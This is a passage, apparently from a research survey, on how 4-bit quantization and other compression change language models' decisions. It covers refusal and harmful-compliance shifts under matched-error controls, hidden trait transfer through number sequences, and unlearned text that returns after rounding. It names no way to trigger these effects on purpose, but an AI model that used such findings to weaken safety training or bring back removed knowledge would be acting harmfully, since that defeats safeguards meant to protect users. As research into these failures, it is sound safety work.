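| Lead of the refusal token | Total variation | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (original) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.024 | 0.0012 |
| 0.2 | 0.049 | 0.0049 |
| 0.0 (tie) | 0.099 | 0.0196 |

Doubling a small change to a model doubles total variation but quadruples KL. KL is never negative and equals zero when the original and changed models agree, so it grows with the square of the change, as the loss does near a trained minimum.

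The flip rate grows in proportion to the size of the perturbation, as total variation does. Suppose margins near zero are spread evenly, with 10% of all positions per logit of margin, and a perturbation moves every margin by 0.2 logits, half of them up and half down. A decision flips only if its margin is below 0.2 logits and moves down, so the flip rate is 0.1 × 0.2 ÷ 2, or 1%. Doubling the perturbation doubles the rate to 2%. KL grows with the square of the perturbation, so the flip rate grows with the square root of KL. A build with a quarter of another's KL therefore still has about half as many flips.

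Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, tested these relations on 802 altered copies of 19 open models. The nine kinds of alteration included three ways of rounding weights, three ways of pruning them, removing whole layers and adding random noise. Each copy read the same text as its original, so a flip could not make their later inputs differ. For a given model and type of text, flips rose roughly as the square root of KL, and all nine kinds of alteration fell within about 5% of one curve. Flips began to depart from this relation at a KL of about 0.25, and most 4-bit builds stay below that level. At 2 bits the relation broke down completely, and 94 to 100% of decisions flipped.

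Converting total variation to a flip rate did not require a curve. The flip rate divided by total variation had a median of 1.05, and 95% of the copies fell between 0.89 and 1.29, so an average total variation of 0.03 means that about 3% of next-token decisions have changed. KL has no such fixed conversion. Felicio found that the same KL could mean up to four times as many flips on one combination of model and text as on another, because KL is averaged before the square root is taken. If 100 tokens each have a KL of 0.01, the average square root is 0.1. If one token has a KL of 1 and the other 99 have a KL of 0, the average KL is the same but the average square root is 0.01.

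The ratio must be near one because of how compression spreads its effect over the tokens, since the definition of total variation doesn't require it. Felicio proves an upper limit on flips for a given total variation, and the copies typically reached only 16% of that limit.

### How closely compression resembles noise

Felicio's most direct evidence is about whether compression narrows or widens the gap between the two leading tokens. At positions where those tokens were close, compression narrowed the gap in 50.4% of cases in the median copy, and in 48.8% to 52.3% of cases in nine out of ten copies. No kind of alteration stood out from the others.

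For a given KL, compression also moved the gap between the leading tokens about as much as *isotropic* noise, which is random noise in the weights that favors no direction. Across all compression methods, the movement was 0.915 to 1.005 times that caused by the noise, with layer removal and the quantization of stored attention data lowest. Felicio then calculated the effect of adding isotropic noise to the original models' logits instead of their weights, matching the noise to each compressed copy by KL. The result reproduced the ratio of flips to total variation with a median error of about 3%. At the same KL, the noise gave 14% more flips than real compression and 11% more total variation, so the two excesses nearly canceled in the ratio.

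This is the best evidence that rounding acts like noise on ordinary text. The text consisted of math problems, exam questions, Wikipedia articles and, in a later test, computer code. Felicio warns against assuming that adapters or fine-tuning behave the same way.

A flip rate also does not measure whether the flips make the model better or worse. Felicio describes two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B that had the same KL and nearly the same flip rate on math problems, but one had lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other had gained 4.8. If copies with such similar KL and flip rates can differ this much in math, they could also differ in refusal.

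### Shrinking margins and fragile refusals

Kaya, Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) studied sixteen models in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them* and concluded that quantization shrinks margins instead of adding random noise to them. In their account, a margin m becomes roughly cm + b, with c usually below one.

Shrinkage alone cannot flip a decision, because multiplying a margin by 0.9 doesn't change its sign, but it makes the decision easier for another disturbance to flip. The offset b can flip decisions, and whether it favors one kind of answer depends on how the margin is defined. If m is the lead of whichever option is winning, a negative b weakens every decision. If m is the score for refusing minus the score for answering, a negative b weakens refusals and strengthens compliance. With c = 0.8 and b = −0.3, every refusal with a margin below 0.375 would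 become compliance, and no compliant reply would become a refusal.

The shrinkage may be compatible with Felicio's even split. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that quantization multiplies every margin by 0.97 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 logits. The multiplication shrinks a margin of 0.2 by only 0.006, so the noise largely determines whether it narrows, which happens 50.8% of the time. The multiplication shrinks a margin of 10 by 0.3, and that margin narrows 84% of the time. The trend would be easy to see among decisions with large margins, which almost never flip, and nearly invisible among the close ones that Felicio examined. Shewale and colleagues also found that margins contracted, by an amount that depended on the quantizer, and that accounting for this did not help them predict flips.

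Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, tested the linear account on a small model that reads a text and picks from a list of options. Its margins moved by a constant instead of shrinking. A straight-line fit still predicted the flip rate on new items to within 1.1 points for rounded copies, but it missed by up to 9 points for copies with layers deleted or other pruning. So margins do not always shrink, though this model has only 421 million parameters and does not generate text.

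The other challenge concerns refusal. *A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips under Post-Training Quantization* (Razan and Shivam, 2026) compared isotropic weight noise with real 4-bit error, using the margin of the reply's first token. In this comparison, the weakest refusals broke, as a noise model would predict. But Kaya reports that the noise model also predicted too few flips. This is harder to explain, because Felicio's noise produced slightly too many flips on ordinary text.

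The two comparisons are not equivalent, because Felicio put the noise in the logits and matched it by KL. Still, the contrast suggests that rounding error disturbs refusal in a way that generic noise does not. It does not show that the disturbance favors compliance, because the extra flips could be evenly balanced between refusal and compliance. Distinguishing the two possibilities would require testing refusal with errors that match the real rounding error in size but not in pattern.

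### Why an even split on ordinary text can hide a one-sided change

Felicio's 50.4% measures how often the leading token lost ground, whichever token it was. A change that always favors the same word can still produce an even split by this measure. For example, a build might raise the logit of "Sure" by 0.3 at every position. This widens the margin where "Sure" is narrowly ahead and narrows it where "Sure" is narrowly behind. If the two situations are equally common in ordinary text, half the affected margins widen and half narrow. On harmful requests, however, a well-trained model nearly always ranks a refusal token first, so the same change narrows almost every margin between refusing and answering "Sure".

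Safety decisions are also too rare to affect the average much. Suppose a test covers 100,000 close decisions, of which 500 are first tokens of replies to harmful requests. If compression narrows all 500 of these and half of the rest, the share of decisions narrowed rises from 50% to 50.25%, well inside the range that Felicio observed.

Rounding errors are also likely to shift the model's decisions on different harmful requests in the same direction, because the gradients of these refusals probably have much in common. Ordinary text involves thousands of word choices whose gradients point in many directions, so the same errors push some choices one way and some the other.

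*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) adds a reason why refusals may also fail at about the same noise level. It studies rounding of the attention data that a model stores for earlier tokens. If one layer largely determines whether a model refuses, the margins of different refusals may be similar. If they are all near 1 logit, noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 would break about one refusal in 2,300, while a standard deviation of 1.5 would break a quarter of them. The paper presents this as an intuition based on an idealized assumption of independence, not as a formal result.

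In *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) tested 50 quantized models on 13 sets of questions about social bias. Up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased even though the overall bias score stayed the same. Uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to change, as a noise model predicts. But the changes affected some social groups more than others, so a group can fare worse even when the overall score stays the same.

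Shewale and colleagues found something similar when they made the choices harder. They gave reward models 1,260 math problems, each with one correct solution and three wrong ones written to be persuasive. In the models below 8 billion parameters, simple 4-bit rounding changed 146 choices for the worse and 54 for the better. A different 4-bit format, tested on ordinary math problems, had changed 104 for the worse and 80 for the better, a difference that chance could explain. The researchers attribute the imbalance to the models having more right choices than wrong ones before rounding. In a second family of models, simple rounding again changed more choices for the worse, but the other format changed more for the better. Both formats start from the same original model and therefore the same right choices, so if that reversal is real, the particular rounding errors must have contributed to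 it.

A low flip rate on familiar material also may not hold on unfamiliar material. Rounding Khan and Tiwari's model to 4 bits changed 4.3% of its decisions on items like those in its training data and 21.4% on questions from public tests, where the model was mostly guessing. Total variation tracked the flips from rounding well on the familiar items but understated them on the unfamiliar ones.

Some inputs are prone to large errors whichever method does the rounding. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pairs of 3- and 4-bit methods on ordinary web text and found an average correlation of 0.82 between the two methods' errors on the same inputs. This correlation measures only the size of the errors, so two rounded versions of a model can disturb the same refusals but push them in opposite directions.

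## The 4-bit rounding error compared with random errors of the same size

If a 4-bit build refuses less often than its original, the model may tend to comply more under errors of this size in general, or the particular errors in this build may have caused the change. To tell these apart, a researcher can add *matched perturbations* to the original weights. These are artificial errors of the same size as the rounding error but with a different pattern.

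*What Makes Quantization for Large Language Models Hard?* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared the effects of rounding error and random noise on general ability. It added noise the size of 8-bit rounding error to the weights and activations of two BLOOM and two LLaMA models, then tested how well they predicted the last word of a passage. The noise hurt the BLOOM models about as much as rounding did, but it hurt the LLaMA models far more. The type of random distribution hardly mattered, but the harm depended on how the noise varied with the size of the values. Noise proportional to each value did the least harm, while noise concentrated on small values almost destroyed performance.

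Those results concern how much damage an error does. Refusal can rise or fall, so the direction of the change also matters. Kaya ran the comparison for refusal and added controls made from the real rounding error.

### Two shifts with opposite signs

Kaya compared 4-bit builds of three chat models with their 16-bit originals. The models were Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, which have three to four billion parameters each. A tool based on the software library MLX made the builds by rounding the weights in groups of 64.

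The original and the build received the same prompts in each of two settings. In the *forced start* (562 prompts), the model continues a reply to a harmful request from a compliant opening that is already written. This tests how readily the model complies once a reply has begun. In the *free start* (400 prompts), the model receives a prompt designed to get around refusal and writes the whole reply itself. Another language model judged whether each reply did what the prompt asked.

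Kaya first checked how often the labels change without any important change to the model. Running the original model twice gave identical text. An 8-bit build, whose errors are far smaller than a 4-bit build's, exactly reproduced only 8%, 35% and 7% of the forced-start replies in the three models. The judge's label changed for 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts, but the net shifts were only +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points, which chance could explain. At 4 bits, roughly twice as many labels changed. That is still not much compared with ordinary use, where replies are randomly sampled. Two sampled runs of the original Llama model disagreed on 18.9% of prompts, slightly more than the original and the 4-bit build did under greedy decoding.

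The 4-bit builds produced these net shifts in harmful compliance, in percentage points:

| Setting | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced start | 0.0 | **+6.2** | −1.6 |
| Free start | **−10.3** | −2.3 | +3.8 |

Only the two shifts in bold were statistically significant. In Qwen2.5-3B, the harmful share rose from 18.0% to 24.2%, with 68 prompts changing toward harm and 33 away from it. In Llama-3.2-3B, compliance fell from 45.0% to 34.8%, with 54 prompts changing toward refusal and 13 toward compliance. Kaya first saw the Llama shift on 200 other prompts, then confirmed it on these 400.

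Kaya also labeled 800 forced-start replies by hand, without knowing which build had produced them. By these labels, the Qwen2.5-3B shift was +19.4 points, with a 95% interval from +6.0 to +33.4. This probably differs from the judge's estimate because Kaya cut replies off at 128 tokens, when many of Qwen2.5-3B's replies had opened with something like a refusal and were just starting to comply. Kaya tended to count these replies as harmful where the judge did not.

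The larger figure also depends on few labels. Kaya labeled all 101 pairs of replies that the judge had rated differently, but these account for only 4.4 points. The other 15 points come from a sample of 50 pairs representing the remaining 461 prompts. In that sample, each of the 25 pairs that the judge had rated harmless on both sides counts as about 16 prompts, or 2.8 points, so five or six such pairs could account for nearly all of the difference. A third source, the safety classifier Llama Guard, gave a shift of +11.0 points. The direction of the shift therefore looks secure, though its size is still uncertain.

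The 4-bit Llama build also refused more harmless requests written in the style of the free-start prompts (15.2%, compared with 9.5% for the original), so it did not become better at recognizing harm. It refused the plainly worded harmless requests in XSTest about as often as the original did.

Lost capability doesn't explain the shifts either, since the model with the largest shift lost the least. Kaya measured the loss by the probability that each build assigned to the original model's replies to 200 harmless prompts. The loss was 0.144 nats per token in Qwen2.5-3B, which means that the probability of a typical token fell by about 13%. In Llama-3.2-3B, which had the largest shift, it was 0.038 nats, or about 4%.

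A modest shift toward compliance remains plausible for Qwen3-4B, despite the null result in the table. In the free-start style, the 4-bit build's refusal rate on harmless requests was 8.6 percentage points lower. Its compliance rate on a separate set of unsafe requests was 3.8 points higher, with an interval that excludes zero.

Both clear shifts also depended on the setting. When Kaya combined the free-start prompts with a generic compliant opening, neither Qwen2.5-3B nor Llama-3.2-3B shifted. The same build, with the same errors, can therefore shift on one kind of prompt and not on another.

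### How to build an error of the same size

For each weight matrix that the tool rounds, Kaya computed the rounding error and added altered versions of it to the original weights. The three example weights from the start of the report show how each version works:

| Original weight | Real error | Mirror | Shuffled | Gaussian | Half-size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.137 | +0.003 | −0.003 | −0.008 | +0.004 | +0.0015 |
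| −0.052 | −0.008 | +0.008 | −0.001 | +0.003 | −0.0040 |
| 0.081 | −0.001 | +0.001 | +0.003 | −0.007 | −0.0005 |

The mirror error is the real error with every sign reversed. A shuffled error keeps the same values but assigns them to different weights within each group of 64. A Gaussian error consists of new random numbers, rescaled so that each row of the matrix has the same *norm* (the square root of the sum of the squared errors) as in the real error. The first four error columns of the table therefore have the same norm. Kaya also halved and doubled the real error.

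None of the altered models could be stored in a 4-bit file, so Kaya stored them all at 16 bits. To check whether this affected the results, Kaya also built a 16-bit copy of each model with the real 4-bit rounding error. The copy's first token matched the true 4-bit build's on at least 99.5% of prompts, and its shifts were +4.8 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −10.7 for Llama-3.2-3B. For Qwen2.5-3B, the copy's shift differed from the 4-bit build's by 1.4 points, which gives an idea of how far an estimate can move for trivial reasons.

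### Reversing and scaling the real error

Kaya tested the full set of controls in the two cases where the 4-bit build had shifted. The table gives the net shift in harmful compliance, in points.

| Error added to the original | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real, in the 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirror | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
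| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Shuffled, three draws | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian, three draws | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |

Each model's behavior moves steadily in one direction as the error goes from mirrored to half-size to real to doubled. A straight line fits the results fairly well, with a slope of +4.6 points per unit of error in Qwen2.5-3B and −7.2 in Llama-3.2-3B.

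The real and mirror results split each shift into a part that reverses with the error and a part that does not. Half the difference between them gives the first part, and their average gives the second:

| | Reverses with the error | Does not reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +4.6 | +1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −7.0 | −3.3 |

Neither mirror result is significant alone, but the part of the shift that reverses with the error's sign is significant in both cases, with 95% intervals of +2.8 to +6.4 and −9.1 to −4.9. Most of each shift therefore behaves like the gradient term of the expansion, which also reverses with the error's sign. For Llama-3.2-3B, the part that does not reverse has an interval of −6.6 to 0.0, so a weak shift toward refusal that does not depend on the error's sign is still possible.

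If the non-reversing part grew with the square of the error, as a curvature term would, doubling the error would shift Llama-3.2-3B by 2 × (−7.0) + 4 × (−3.3), or about −27 points. The measured shift was −17.8 points, closer to the −14 expected from the reversing part alone. An exact match was unlikely, though, because the expansion describes a score on one prompt, while these figures count the prompts whose outcome changed.

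In Llama-3.2-3B, the real error lowered the log-likelihood by 0.038 nats per token, and the mirror lowered it by 0.061. Splitting these losses in the same way gives a reversing part of −0.012 and a non-reversing part of +0.050. The loss of likelihood therefore depends mainly on the term that grows with the square of the error, whereas compliance depends mainly on the term proportional to the error.

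Small errors can therefore change refusal without much visible damage. Halving Llama-3.2-3B's rounding error left more than half of the behavioral shift (−5.8 points) but only about an eighth of the likelihood loss (0.005 nats per token). That loss lowers the probability of a typical token by about 0.5%, which Kaya considers probably too small for a routine check of text quality to detect. No common tool produces a half-size error, but a real build with a similarly small loss could have a similar shift that goes unnoticed.

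### How unusual the real error is

The six random errors averaged +0.4 points in Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 in Llama-3.2-3B. Both averages are compatible with zero, and the real build differed clearly from the average in each model, so Kaya classified both shifts as "rounding-specific" under a rule set in advance.

The results show that the direction of the shift depends on the specific error, so these models do not react the same way to every disturbance of that size. But the results do not establish that rounding errors are more directional than other errors. Kaya computed the intervals for the difference between the rounding error and the random errors by resampling the prompts while keeping the same six random errors. The intervals show that the rounding error differs from the average of those six, but a seventh random error might differ from that average too.

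A better test compares the real error's shift with the spread of the shifts from the random errors. The random shifts have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points in Qwen2.5-3B and 5.0 in Llama-3.2-3B, which puts the real error's shift about 2.8 and 1.8 standard deviations from their mean. Six random errors give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Allowing for that, and assuming the shifts are normally distributed, a seventh random error would produce a shift at least as far from the mean about 5% of the time in Qwen2.5-3B and 15% of the time in Llama-3.2-3B. For the 16-bit copies of the real error, which are built in the same way as the random errors, the distances are 2.1 and 1.9 standard deviations.

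Even these figures may overstate how much the rounding error differs from random errors, because Kaya ran the full set of controls only where rounding had clearly shifted behavior. Testing three models in two settings gave six chances for an ordinary error to have an unusually large effect. In Qwen3-4B's forced start, where rounding had little effect, Kaya also tested a mirror, two shuffled errors and one Gaussian error, and all four stayed within 1.1 points of the original.

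In Llama-3.2-3B, some random errors also shifted compliance. Two of the shuffled errors lowered it by 7.3 and 6.0 points, and one Gaussian error raised it by 6.5 points, all with intervals that exclude zero. The earlier argument about shared gradients predicts such shifts, and their direction varies from one random draw to the next.

None of the random errors had a clear effect in Qwen2.5-3B. Their estimated effects have a spread of 2.1 points, not much larger than the uncertainty of about 1.7 points in each estimate, so the true effects may be closer to zero than they appear. That would make the 4-bit rounding error more unusual than the simple calculation suggests.

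The two kinds of random error also seem to differ in Llama-3.2-3B. The shuffled errors caused an average shift of −4.8 points, nearly half the real shift, while the Gaussian errors caused an average shift of +2.5. All three shuffled results were lower than all three Gaussian ones. This may be chance, because the results would separate completely, in one direction or the other, one time in ten if both kinds of error had the same effect. But shuffling preserves some features of the rounding error, including the average error in each group of 64 weights, and one of those features could be moving the model toward refusal, though Kaya did not test this.

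A later experiment with similar controls shows how widely shuffled errors can vary. In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, Masud and Shefa (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on number sequences written by a copy of the model that they had told to prefer pandas. The sequences contained no references to pandas, but the trained models named the panda as their favorite animal with a probability of about 55%, compared with 17% for models trained on neutral number sequences. This transfer of a trait through unrelated data is called *subliminal learning*. Masud and Shefa divided the gap between the trained and neutral models after rounding by the gap at 16 bits, so a value of 1 means that rounding left the gap unchanged.

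With a 4-bit method called HQQ, the preference was 1.33 and 1.40 in two separately trained models. The mirror error gave 0.90 for both. The four shuffled errors, which randomly rearranged the values of the real error, gave results from 0.22, which nearly erased the preference, to 1.58, which strengthened it more than rounding did. The real error's effect was well within that range. A second 4-bit method, NF4, had errors of almost the same size but reduced the preference to about 0.3.

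This supports Kaya's finding that the pattern of an error matters as well as its size, and it shows why six random draws are too few to conclude that rounding has a special effect. However, preferring an animal is very different from refusing a request, and the effect may depend on how the model acquired the preference. Models trained on text that openly praised pandas were more stable, with values from 0.64 to 1.19 across the same error patterns. Those models had also needed much less training, so Masud and Shefa could not tell whether the type of training or the size of the weight changes made them more stable.

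Other behaviors also vary between random draws. *Bits or permutations?* (Khan, L and Misri, 2026) measured how strongly a 0.6-billion-parameter model favored particular answer positions in multiple-choice questions, on a scale where zero means no preference. The original model scored 0.15 and the 4-bit version 0.53. Two draws of noise matched to the rounding error scored 0.15 and 0.37. With only the first draw, rounding would have looked like the sole cause of the increase in bias. *One Model, Two Precisions* (Khan and T, 2026) used disagreement between copies of a model to predict wrong answers, and the results from three matched-noise draws ranged from below the rounding result to well above it.

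### Other 4-bit formats

Builds from other tools also test whether the pattern matters. AWQ and GPTQ, which use sample text, wrote the same format as Kaya's default build. MXFP4 gives each block of 32 weights a power-of-two scale and uses an uneven grid. *CertiSum* (2026) lists the grid's positive values as 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 times the scale. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) describes Q4_K_M, a popular llama.cpp format, as arranging weights in blocks of 256 with smaller groups inside.

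| Build | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 4.50 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | build failed | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | −1.2 | +2.5 |

The number of bits does not predict these results. Q4_K_M shifted neither model significantly, but a finer version of the default format, also at 5.00 bits per weight, shifted Qwen2.5-3B by +4.1 points. Q4_K_M still changed the labels on 15.8% of Qwen2.5-3B's prompts and 11.5% of Llama-3.2-3B's, but those changes nearly cancelled out. Kaya notes that no Q4_K_M build in Kadadekar's larger audit changed refusal by more than 3 points, but found no measurement that could identify a safe build in advance.

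The loss of likelihood also doesn't predict the shifts. MXFP4 reduced likelihood the most in all three models, yet it left Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start behavior almost unchanged. But in 10.5% of replies to harmless prompts, the MXFP4 build of that model failed to stop and went on to invent the user's next message.

Kaya also compared the directions of the errors using their cosine, which is 1 for errors that point the same way and 0 for errors at right angles. In Llama-3.2-3B, the median cosine between a matrix's default error and its GPTQ error was 0.32, and for its MXFP4 error it was 0.07. Yet MXFP4 shifted the model further than the default build did, in the same direction.

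The small overlap between the two errors can hardly explain this. MXFP4's errors are about 1.27 times as large as the default ones, so the part that lies along the default error is about 0.07 × 1.27, or 9%, of the default error's size. If compliance falls by about 7 points per unit of default error, that part would account for roughly 0.6 of the 16 points. The rest must come from the parts of MXFP4's error that don't overlap with the default error.

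One possible reason is that Llama-3.2-3B has a weak tendency to shift toward refusal on these prompts. The default, GPTQ and MXFP4 builds and all three shuffled errors moved it that way, as did the part of the default shift that didn't reverse with the error's sign. But AWQ, Q4_K_M and the three Gaussian errors gave estimates of varying size in the other direction. Testing the MXFP4 error with its sign reversed would help, because a general tendency would still move the model toward refusal, while an effect of that specific error would not.

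### Movement along the refusal direction

If an error pushes a model's activations along the refusal direction, researchers might be able to predict a shift without generating any replies. Kaya tested this by measuring how far the activations lie along the original model's refusal direction (the *projection*) when the model starts to write. A lower projection should mean less refusal.

The projections of the 4-bit builds moved as expected. In Qwen2.5-3B's forced start, the projection fell by 0.80 with the real error and rose by 0.13 with the mirror error. In Llama-3.2-3B's free start, it rose by 0.13 with the real error and fell by 0.13 with the mirror error.

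Across all the builds, however, the projection predicted behavior poorly. In Qwen2.5-3B, one Gaussian error lowered the projection by 0.66 and MXFP4 lowered it by 0.61, but neither made the model more compliant. The default build lowered it by 1.42 in the free start, without a significant shift in behavior. Over 15 builds, the rank correlation between changes in projection and changes in compliance was −0.44, which could be due to chance. In Llama-3.2-3B it was −0.54 over 14 builds, just past the usual threshold for significance. But the doubled error, which produced the most refusals in that model, moved the projection toward compliance.

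One possible reason for the failure is that a large share of the fall in Qwen2.5-3B's projection does not depend on the error's sign, so other errors of the same size may cause a similar fall. The real and mirror results give −0.47 for the part that reverses with the sign and −0.34 for the part that does not. If the first part grows in proportion to the error and the second grows as its square, doubling the error should lower the projection by 2.3, close to the measured 2.16. In behavior, however, the part that reverses was about three times as large as the other.

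Masud and Shefa found a similar mismatch with their panda preference. Training had added a direction to the model's activations, and both HQQ and matched Gaussian noise preserved more than 93% of its strength. But HQQ raised the probability of answering "panda", while all three noise draws lowered it.

A projection measures the activations along only one direction, at one layer and one point in the text. The next token also depends on the rest of the activations, on the later layers, and on how close the competing tokens already were in probability. In the forced start, the opening of the reply is fixed, so the outcome depends on whether the model returns to refusing later, which a single measurement at the start may not capture.

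## Whether quantization undoes safety training

Kaya's two models shifted in opposite directions under 4-bit rounding, but a popular explanation of lost refusals predicts the same direction in nearly every model. Developers first train a model to predict text, which produces a *pretrained* model, and then train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. This later training may move each weight by much less than a quantization step. If so, most weights round to the same value as they would have without it, and the 4-bit version should behave more like the pretrained model.

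*Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes quantized models as reverting to unsafe behavior in this way. If this *reversion hypothesis* is right, most quantized models should comply with more harmful requests than their originals. They should also refuse fewer harmless ones, because a pretrained model has not been trained to refuse any request.

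### What rounding does to a small trained change

Suppose that quantization rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of 0.01 and that safety training raised each weight by 0.0005. A weight's rounded value changes only if the increase carries it past the midpoint between two multiples. If weights are equally likely to lie anywhere between midpoints, 0.0005 ÷ 0.01, or 5%, of them will cross one. The other 95% round to the same value as they would have without safety training.

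Quantization preserves the average change from training, even though it erases the change in 95% of the weights. The other 5% cross a midpoint between quantized values and jump by a full 0.01, which is 20 times the trained change. Averaged over all the weights, that is 0.0005, exactly the change training produced.

The average matters because a model's scores depend on sums over very many weights. If a score were the sum of a million such weights, training would raise it by 500. If the versions of the model from before and after training were both rounded, their scores would still differ by 500 on average, with a standard deviation of only about 2. With 100 weights, the change from training would be 0.05 and the standard deviation 0.02, so rounding could distort it badly. A change spread over many weights therefore survives rounding much better than one that depends on a few.

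A quantized chat model is the trained chat model plus a rounding error, so quantization reverses the training only if that error points opposite to the change that training made. If the weights are spread evenly between grid values, the error averages zero regardless of what the training did. Its standard deviation is 0.0029, nearly six times the trained change, so it could easily disrupt refusal without undoing the training.

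The argument fails if the weights start on the grid. Suppose someone unpacks a 4-bit model, gives it safety training that moves each weight by 0.0005, and rounds the weights to the same grid again. Every weight returns to its starting value, which erases the safety training.

### Updates lost during training

Storing the weights on a coarse grid throughout training can also erase small updates, because each one is rounded before the next is applied. If the grid's steps are 0.01, an update of 0.0005 rounds back to the starting value, so a thousand of them leave the weight unchanged. In higher precision, the same updates would move the weight by 0.5, or 50 steps, and rounding once at the end would change the result by at most 0.005. *Stochastic rounding* is one remedy. It would move the weight up a full step 5% of the time, so a thousand updates would add 0.5 on average.

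A model can still improve when rounding erases most of its weight updates, at least late in training. Shang (2026), in *Predicting Lost Updates Is Not Enough to Choose a Rounding Policy*, continued training a small language model, Pythia-410M, while rounding its weight matrices to an 8-bit format after each update. In the runs that kept the optimizer's memory of earlier updates, about 99.7% of the weights stayed the same at a typical update. Yet nearest rounding gave the best results, lowering the loss from 2.434 to between 2.421 and 2.422 after 256 updates, compared with about 2.427 for weights kept in 32 bits. Stochastic rounding raised the loss to between 2.447 and 2.450. The order was the same on all three training schedules, whether or not Shang reset the optimizer.

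Shang's earlier runs, which trained GPT-2-type models from scratch for 10,000 updates, gave the opposite result. Stochastic rounding recovered roughly 89 to 92% of what nearest rounding had lost. The results may differ because a nearly finished model has little left to learn, so many of the updates it lost were noise from particular batches of text. Either way, the share of weights that round back to their old value is a poor guide to how much learning a model loses.

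### Unlearned knowledge that returns at 4 bits

The best evidence for reversion comes from *unlearning*, which is further training meant to make a model forget something. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) started with models that had learned BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. They tried two basic methods. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse to make the text less likely, while negative preference optimization treats the text as an example of what not to write. They used each method alone and with two safeguards meant to preserve the model's other knowledge.

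The models unlearned with a safeguard retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. Rounding their weights to 4 bits raised this to 83%. The table shows how closely the models' continuations of passages from the novels matched the real text, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the novels | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
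| Gradient ascent, with a safeguard | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Preference optimization, with a safeguard | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A model that had never trained on the novels scored 14.3 in full precision and 13.6 at 4 bits, so rounding by itself does not raise the score. Gradient ascent alone resisted rounding, but it had also destroyed the knowledge the model was meant to keep.

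General damage can't easily explain these results, because rounding also repaired some of the harm that unlearning had done. In the model unlearned by gradient ascent with a safeguard, rounding raised the score for knowledge it was meant to keep from 33.7 to 51.3, close to the 4-bit original model's score of 50.5. The choice of quantization tool made little difference. On the news articles, unlearning by the same method reduced the matching score to 14.1, and nearest rounding, AWQ and GPTQ raised it to 33.8, 33.7 and 33.2. In Kaya's refusal tests, by contrast, the choice of tool could change the direction of the shift.

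Zhang and colleagues' explanation is less convincing than their results. They argue that because unlearning uses very small updates, the original and unlearned weights mostly round to the same values. In their example, the grid values are 25 apart and a weight must move by more than 12.5 to round differently. But that threshold applies only to a weight that starts exactly on a grid value. A weight of 12 rounds to 0, and moving it up by just over 0.5 makes it round to 25. As in the earlier calculation, the average change survives rounding.

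Another possible explanation is that the rounding error is so much larger than the unlearning change that it alters how the network responds to that change. The effect of a small change depends on the gradient, which is different once every weight has moved. Adding random errors of the same size to the unlearned models would help distinguish between the two explanations. If they also restored the knowledge, a return to the old rounded values could not be the cause.

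Under either explanation, larger changes should survive rounding better, and they did. Zhang and colleagues repeated the unlearning with a higher learning rate, updating only the parts of the model most relevant to the forgotten text. With preference optimization and a safeguard, the matching score stayed at 0.0 after rounding, whereas with ordinary updates it had risen from 3.2 to 66.0. But the stronger updates left one of the new models unable to answer any questions on a test of general facts.

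Whether this carries over to safety training depends on how much that training changes the weights. Unlearning studies typically use peak learning rates of 0.00001 or less, while Meta trained Llama 3 8B with a peak of 0.0003. Rounding also doesn't always weaken small trained changes. In Masud and Shefa's experiment, one 4-bit method strengthened a trained preference for pandas and another removed most of it.

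### Steering a build away from the pretrained model

Wee and colleagues designed a quantization method on the assumption that builds drift back toward the pretrained model. Before rounding, their tool multiplies each weight matrix by an adjustable matrix T and the layer's input by its inverse. This leaves the full-precision output unchanged but alters the numbers that the tool has to round. Other methods choose T so that the quantized model reproduces the original's output. Wee and colleagues choose it to minimize

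loss = KL(chat ‖ quantized) − α · KL(pretrained ‖ quantized)

where each KL term compares two models' next-token probabilities. Minimizing this pulls the quantized model toward the chat model and pushes it away from the pretrained one. The first term covers the 500 tokens that the chat model considers most likely, and the second covers the 500 whose probabilities differ most between the chat and pretrained models. The main experiments use α = 0.75.

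Suppose only two tokens matter: "I", which opens a refusal, and "1", which opens an answer. The chat model gives "I" a probability of 90%, the pretrained model gives it 20%, and in both models the rest goes to "1". Apart from a constant, the loss is −0.75 ln q("I") + 0.5 ln q("1"), where q is the quantized model's probability. The loss falls as q("I") rises and as q("1") falls.

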